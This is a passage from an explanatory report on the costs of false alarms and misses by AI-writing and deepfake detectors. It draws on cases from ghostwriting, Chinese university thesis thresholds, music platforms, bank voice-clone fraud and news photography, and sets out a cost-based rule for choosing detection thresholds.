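The American ghostwriter Sally McGraw sent a prospective client a writing sample, hoping for a bigger commission. The client replied that several detectors had flagged it as machine-written. McGraw told NPR that she had written all of it herself (*Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, 2026). The client paid her for the sample but hired someone else. McGraw blames the detectors, while the client says she based her choice on experience and fit. McGraw had nobody to appeal to, and she didn't press the point because the job was small. She has since stopped using em dashes and certain words, and she sometimes leaves out commas to make her prose look less regular.

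Academic authors accused of using AI can at least argue with an editor. In *After being falsely branded an AI plagiarist, how can I accuse students?* (Times Higher Education, January 2026), the researcher David Mingay described how an editor told him that software had judged his team's paper to be mainly AI-written, partly because of its "unusually high fluency". The team had declared in the paper that they used no generative AI at any stage. Because the editor had referred to the paper by the title of an unrelated study, Mingay asked whether the warning was meant for someone else. It wasn't, and the editor wanted a major rewrite.

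The evidence is thinner for musicians. *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians* (Boisvert, 2026) lists four detection services that have flagged human-made songs. Boisvert warns that artists could lose their place on streaming services, their audience and their income, partly because some independent platforms, such as Bandcamp, ban AI-generated music. She doesn't name a musician who has lost money this way.

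The value of an appeal depends on who hears it. The Young Reporter (2026), a student publication in Hong Kong, describes a student called Chris who sent his school evidence that he had written a flagged assignment, but his appeal was rejected. Caleb Lai, a psychology student in Britain, had the same problem, but his professor met him to discuss his choice of words. The publication asked 12 Hong Kong institutions about their policies and got two answers. The Chinese University of Hong Kong said students can appeal through an interview, and Hong Kong Baptist University said teachers may ask for drafts and records of AI use.

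### The 20% limit in China

Many Chinese universities and journals attach fixed consequences to a text's "AI rate", the share of it that detection software judges to be AI-generated. *“AI检出率”致作者陷自证困局* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) reports that Sichuan University allows up to 20% in humanities theses and 15% in science, engineering and medicine, while Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics fails anything above 40%. In *AIGC检测结论和研究者真实的智力劳动发生冲突* (Zhou and Ma, 2026), a teacher in Jiangsu province says that students there may defend a thesis scoring below 20%, must first revise one scoring between 20% and 40%, and can't defend one above 40%.

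The consequences can go beyond a delay, since China's law on academic degrees lets a university withhold or revoke a degree for ghostwriting. Wang Jiarui (2026), in *AIGC检测介入学位论文AI代写的技术审视与法理反思*, writes that universities generally treat AI ghostwriting as misconduct and rely mainly on outside companies' detection results to identify it.

Zhu and Wu describe a researcher in traditional Chinese medicine, whom they call Xiao Ma. CNKI, the main Chinese academic database, also sells AI detection, and after it upgraded its software, one of his articles scored 35%. The journal required a score below 20% and wouldn't accept a signed guarantee that he had written the text himself. He asked CNKI for a human review, but more than ten days later he hadn't heard back. He rewrote one article until it passed, and the journal then returned it for being too colloquial. If he can't publish in time, his application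 for promotion will be delayed by a year.

A university can't tell from a 20% limit on the AI rate how likely a student over the limit is to have cheated, or how many honest students it will accuse. To estimate false accusations, it would have to measure how many honest theses score above 20%, and that number can change whenever the software does. Cheng (2026), in *论文“质检”不能过多倚靠AI检测*, describes a paper that passed at the end of September and came back with long passages marked as AI a month later, after a software upgrade. Liu Xiaoming, a computer scientist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, told Zhou and Ma that current detectors are about 80% to 90% accurate. If a detector were right about 90% of honest theses and 90% of AI-written ones, and a fifth of theses were AI-written, about 31% of the students barred because of it would be innocent.

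Students also pay for the checks. CNKI charges individuals 2 yuan per thousand characters, so one check of a 30,000-character thesis costs 60 yuan. A student told Zhou and Ma they had spent nearly 500 yuan on repeated checks to get one course paper under the limit. A postgraduate quoted in Yicai Global's *Universities’ AI Detection Thresholds Draw Student Complaints Over False Positives* spent 780 yuan, about $110, on revisions and retests. Cheng points out that the companies that decide what counts as AI writing have a conflict of interest, because they earn more when their results fluctuate.

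Li Tong, a professor at Renmin University of China, told Zhou and Ma that his school checks every thesis but sets no fixed percentage. If the score is high, the student has to go back to the experimental records, code and data to account for the passage.

### Whose work gets flagged

In a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, seven detectors flagged most English essays by non-native speakers. The researchers also tested a likely cause. The detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a narrower vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the same essays, the average false-alarm rate fell from 61.3% to about 12%.

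The best commercial detectors may no longer have this fault in English, since the admissions-essay study found no gap for international applicants. Li Tong still considers false alarms common on translated, reworded and non-native writing, and the students Yicai interviewed complained most about abstracts and English translations. These impressions and complaints can't supply error rates, but they suggest that in Chinese universities the type of text matters as much as the writer's first language.

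Some of the flagged texts were certainly written by humans. Xinhua's *As Chinese universities use AI detectors to screen theses* (2026) reports that detectors rated passages by Lu Xun and Zhu Ziqing, two classic authors of the early twentieth century, as more than 80% AI. Wang Feng, a dean at East China Normal University, told Xinhua that the habits detectors associate with AI come largely from classic literature. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, gave NPR a different explanation: many detectors use a language model to measure how predictable a text is, and texts the model was trained on score as unusually predictable. If he is right, the classics are a special case, and an unpublished thesis is less likely to be falsely flagged than these results suggest. Wang Feng's explanation would put anyone who writes polished, conventional prose at risk.

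Music has a similar pattern. Boisvert reports that electronic music draws the most false alarms, including tracks from the 1980s, which can't be AI-generated. Drum machines, sequencers and altered voices seem to trigger the detectors. False alarms also harm newcomers more, because they depend on smaller labels and distributors that use automatic detectors, while established artists can rely on the industry's own labelling standards.

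### What missed fakes have cost

In January 2024 a finance employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with deepfakes of the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues, and sent the fraudsters about $25 million in 15 transfers. Losses on that scale are rare, but they greatly raise the average cost of a missed fake.

The FBI's figures for 2025 include more than 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of nearly $900 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. That average is a poor measure of the cost of a missed deepfake, because the complaints cover any use of AI that a victim noticed, including chatbot-written messages, and people who lose a lot are probably more likely to complain.

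Sexual deepfakes do harm even when they fool no one. The person shown usually knows the video is fake, and so may everyone who shares it. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, counted 3,440 AI-made videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. A platform would also have to take down a genuine recording published without consent, so its threshold for "fake" matters much less here than its ability to recognise sexual content and establish consent.

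Raza found that fewer than 1% of the 438 papers on deepfake detection addressed sexual images of private people or voice-clone scams. She blames researchers' reuse of old benchmarks, the ethical difficulty of collecting such material, and media attention to fakes of famous people. Her paper relies partly on incident databases, which miss fakes that victims don't report, though they probably undercount sexual images more than political fakes.

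Political deception has done less measurable harm. Before New Hampshire's primary election in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the consultant behind the calls, $6 million, although a jury later acquitted him of state criminal charges. Raza concludes that the widely predicted flood of damaging political deepfakes did not arrive in 2024. That is some evidence that a missed political fake usually does little harm, but a single convincing one just before a close election could do a lot, and the record so far doesn't rule that out.

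### Doubt about real recordings

Fakes also do harm when people stop believing genuine material. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians can benefit from this. In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults read or watched reports of real political scandals, followed by an invented response from the politician. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. This worked when the evidence was a written report but largely failed when it was a video, the kind of evidence that deepfakes threaten. The experiments predate today's video generators, so the benefit may have grown since.

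In *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust and Fuels Overconfidence*, Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024) varied the share of false headlines from 17% to 83% in two experiments with 2,735 Americans. People who saw more false headlines trusted the news in general less afterwards, but they didn't rate the individual headlines as less accurate.

In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong fact-checks, media-literacy tips or news coverage about misinformation. All three reduced belief in false items, but also in true ones.

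If this applies to deepfake labels, each visible label has a small cost, s, even when it is correct, because it makes people doubt other, genuine items. Labelling an item that has a chance q of being fake then costs (1 − q) × Cf + s on average, and leaving it alone costs q × Cm. The label is worthwhile when

q > (Cf + s) / (Cf + Cm)

If the two errors are equally bad and s is a tenth as bad as either, the cut-off rises from 50% to 55%. An operator can avoid s by checking an item privately, which is one reason to treat a bank's extra security question differently from a public label.

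### Essays, calls, labels and photographs

A threshold implies that one false alarm is as bad as a certain number of misses. That number is the likelihood ratio at the threshold multiplied by the odds that an item is fake.

If a university caps false alarms at 1% for the detector that catches 80% of fakes, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the peak of the human essays' scores. The peak for AI-written essays is 3.17 standard deviations above the human one, so a score exactly at the threshold is about 10.5 times as likely for an AI-written essay as for a human one. If 20% of essays are AI-written, that score raises the odds that an essay is AI-written from 1:4 to 2.6:1, or a 72% chance. Accusing a student with that score makes sense only if a false accusation is no more than 2.6 times as bad as missing an AI-written essay.

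Few teachers would agree that a false accusation is only 2.6 times as bad as a missed AI essay. If they think it is ten times as bad, the false-alarm rate should be 0.3%, and the detector would catch 66% of AI essays. If they think it is 100 times as bad, the rate should be about 0.026%, and the detector would catch 38%. A ratio of 2.6 is easier to defend if a flag leads only to a conversation about the essay.

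| Use | Who bears a false alarm | Who bears a miss | Can someone undo it? | Threshold | Implied cost of a false alarm, in misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essay | the student | classmates, and whoever relies on the degree | a false alarm sometimes, on appeal | 1% ceiling, 20% fakes | 2.6 |
| Bank call | the caller, briefly | the customer or the bank | a false alarm usually, by calling back | 1% ceiling, one fake in 1,074 | about 0.01 |
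| Platform label | the creator | viewers | a false alarm partly, by removing the label | label anything more likely fake than not | 1 |
| Newsroom photograph | the photographer | readers, and the paper's reputation | a miss partly, by a correction | reject anything with more than a 5% chance of being fake | about 0.05 |

At a bank where one call in 1,074 is fake, the same 1% ceiling on false alarms is right only if missing a cloned voice is about 100 times as bad as checking a genuine caller needlessly. That ratio looks too low. If an average missed fraud loses $10,000 and a check costs $5 of everyone's time, the ratio is 2,000, and the bank should accept false alarms on about 8% of genuine calls to catch 96% of the fakes. British banks usually have to refund payments that a customer didn't authorise, so they bear much of the cost of a miss and have a reason to get the threshold right. Universities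 bear little of the harm from either error, which may be why they still use round numbers like 1% and 20%.

Platforms can remove a wrong label, but by then the people who saw it have often stopped paying attention. In 2024 Instagram put a "Made with AI" label on an old photograph of a basketball game taken by Pete Souza, a former White House photographer. He suspected a cropping tool had triggered the label and said he couldn't remove it. After similar complaints from other photographers, Meta, which owns Instagram, changed the wording to "AI info". A milder label does less harm when it is wrong, even if the detector stays the same, but it also gives viewers less information.

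An editor who rejects any photograph with more than a 5% chance of being fake treats publishing a fake as 19 times as bad as losing a genuine picture. News agencies can recall a picture, as several did within hours in March 2024 after finding that someone had altered a family portrait of the Princess of Wales, but copies stay in circulation. The strict threshold is reasonable only while a rejection remains private. If the newspaper announced that the photographer had submitted a fake, the harm from a false alarm would be closer to the student's. Neil Clarke, editor of the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, made the same distinction to NPR: "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation."

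Successful appeals reduce the harm of a false alarm. Suppose a lasting false accusation is as bad as 100 missed essays, and the hearing itself is as bad as five. If no appeals succeed, a false alarm is as bad as 105 missed essays. If appeals clear four innocent students in five, it is as bad as 25 on average (5 + 20). When 20% of essays are AI-written, this difference lets the university lower its threshold and catch 55% of them instead of 37%. The false-alarm rate rises from about 0.02% to 0.12%, but only one in five of those errors would stand after appeal. A university needs to know how often its appeals succeed before it can lower the threshold on this basis.

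### When AI use becomes ordinary

The harm an error does depends on what people think of AI, and attitudes are changing. East China Normal University's original 20% limit applied only to text students used unchanged. Zhang Linghan, a professor of AI law in Beijing, told Xinhua that polishing language or searching the literature with AI generally shouldn't count as misconduct. As such views spread, missing an AI-polished essay matters less, and a student flagged by a detector has less to be ashamed of. But a student can still lose a degree under an old rule, even if many classmates break it too.

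Ordinary use can make honest work look odd. In April 2025 Wang Jing, an undergraduate at Renmin University, ran her thesis through CNKI's detector and got 1.3%. She told China Youth Daily that this was far too low, and worried that the university would pick her thesis for blind review because of it.

Another cost grows with the number of honest writers, whether or not anyone accuses them. Examples include McGraw's missing commas, Xiao Ma's rewritten article, and the market in services that promise to lower a text's AI rate. The cost rule counts only errors in judging items, so it omits this cost. An operator could add it to the cost of running the detector at all.

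The change affects fraud differently, because the harm comes from the theft. Suppose nine in ten synthetic-voice calls to a bank come to be made by customers' own AI assistants or by people who have lost the ability to speak. The average harm of letting a synthetic voice through then falls to a tenth of what it was. A detector that never mistook a human for a machine would still cause nine needless checks for every fraud it stopped. The bank would do better to look for signs of fraud than for synthetic speech.

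In universities, rising prevalence could be offset if teachers come to see missed fakes as less harmful. If AI essays go from 20% to 80% of submissions, the odds that an essay is AI-written rise 16-fold, and the cost rule lowers β by the same factor. But if teachers now think an undetected AI essay is only a sixteenth as bad as before, and a false accusation is just as bad, β returns to its original value and the threshold shouldn't move.
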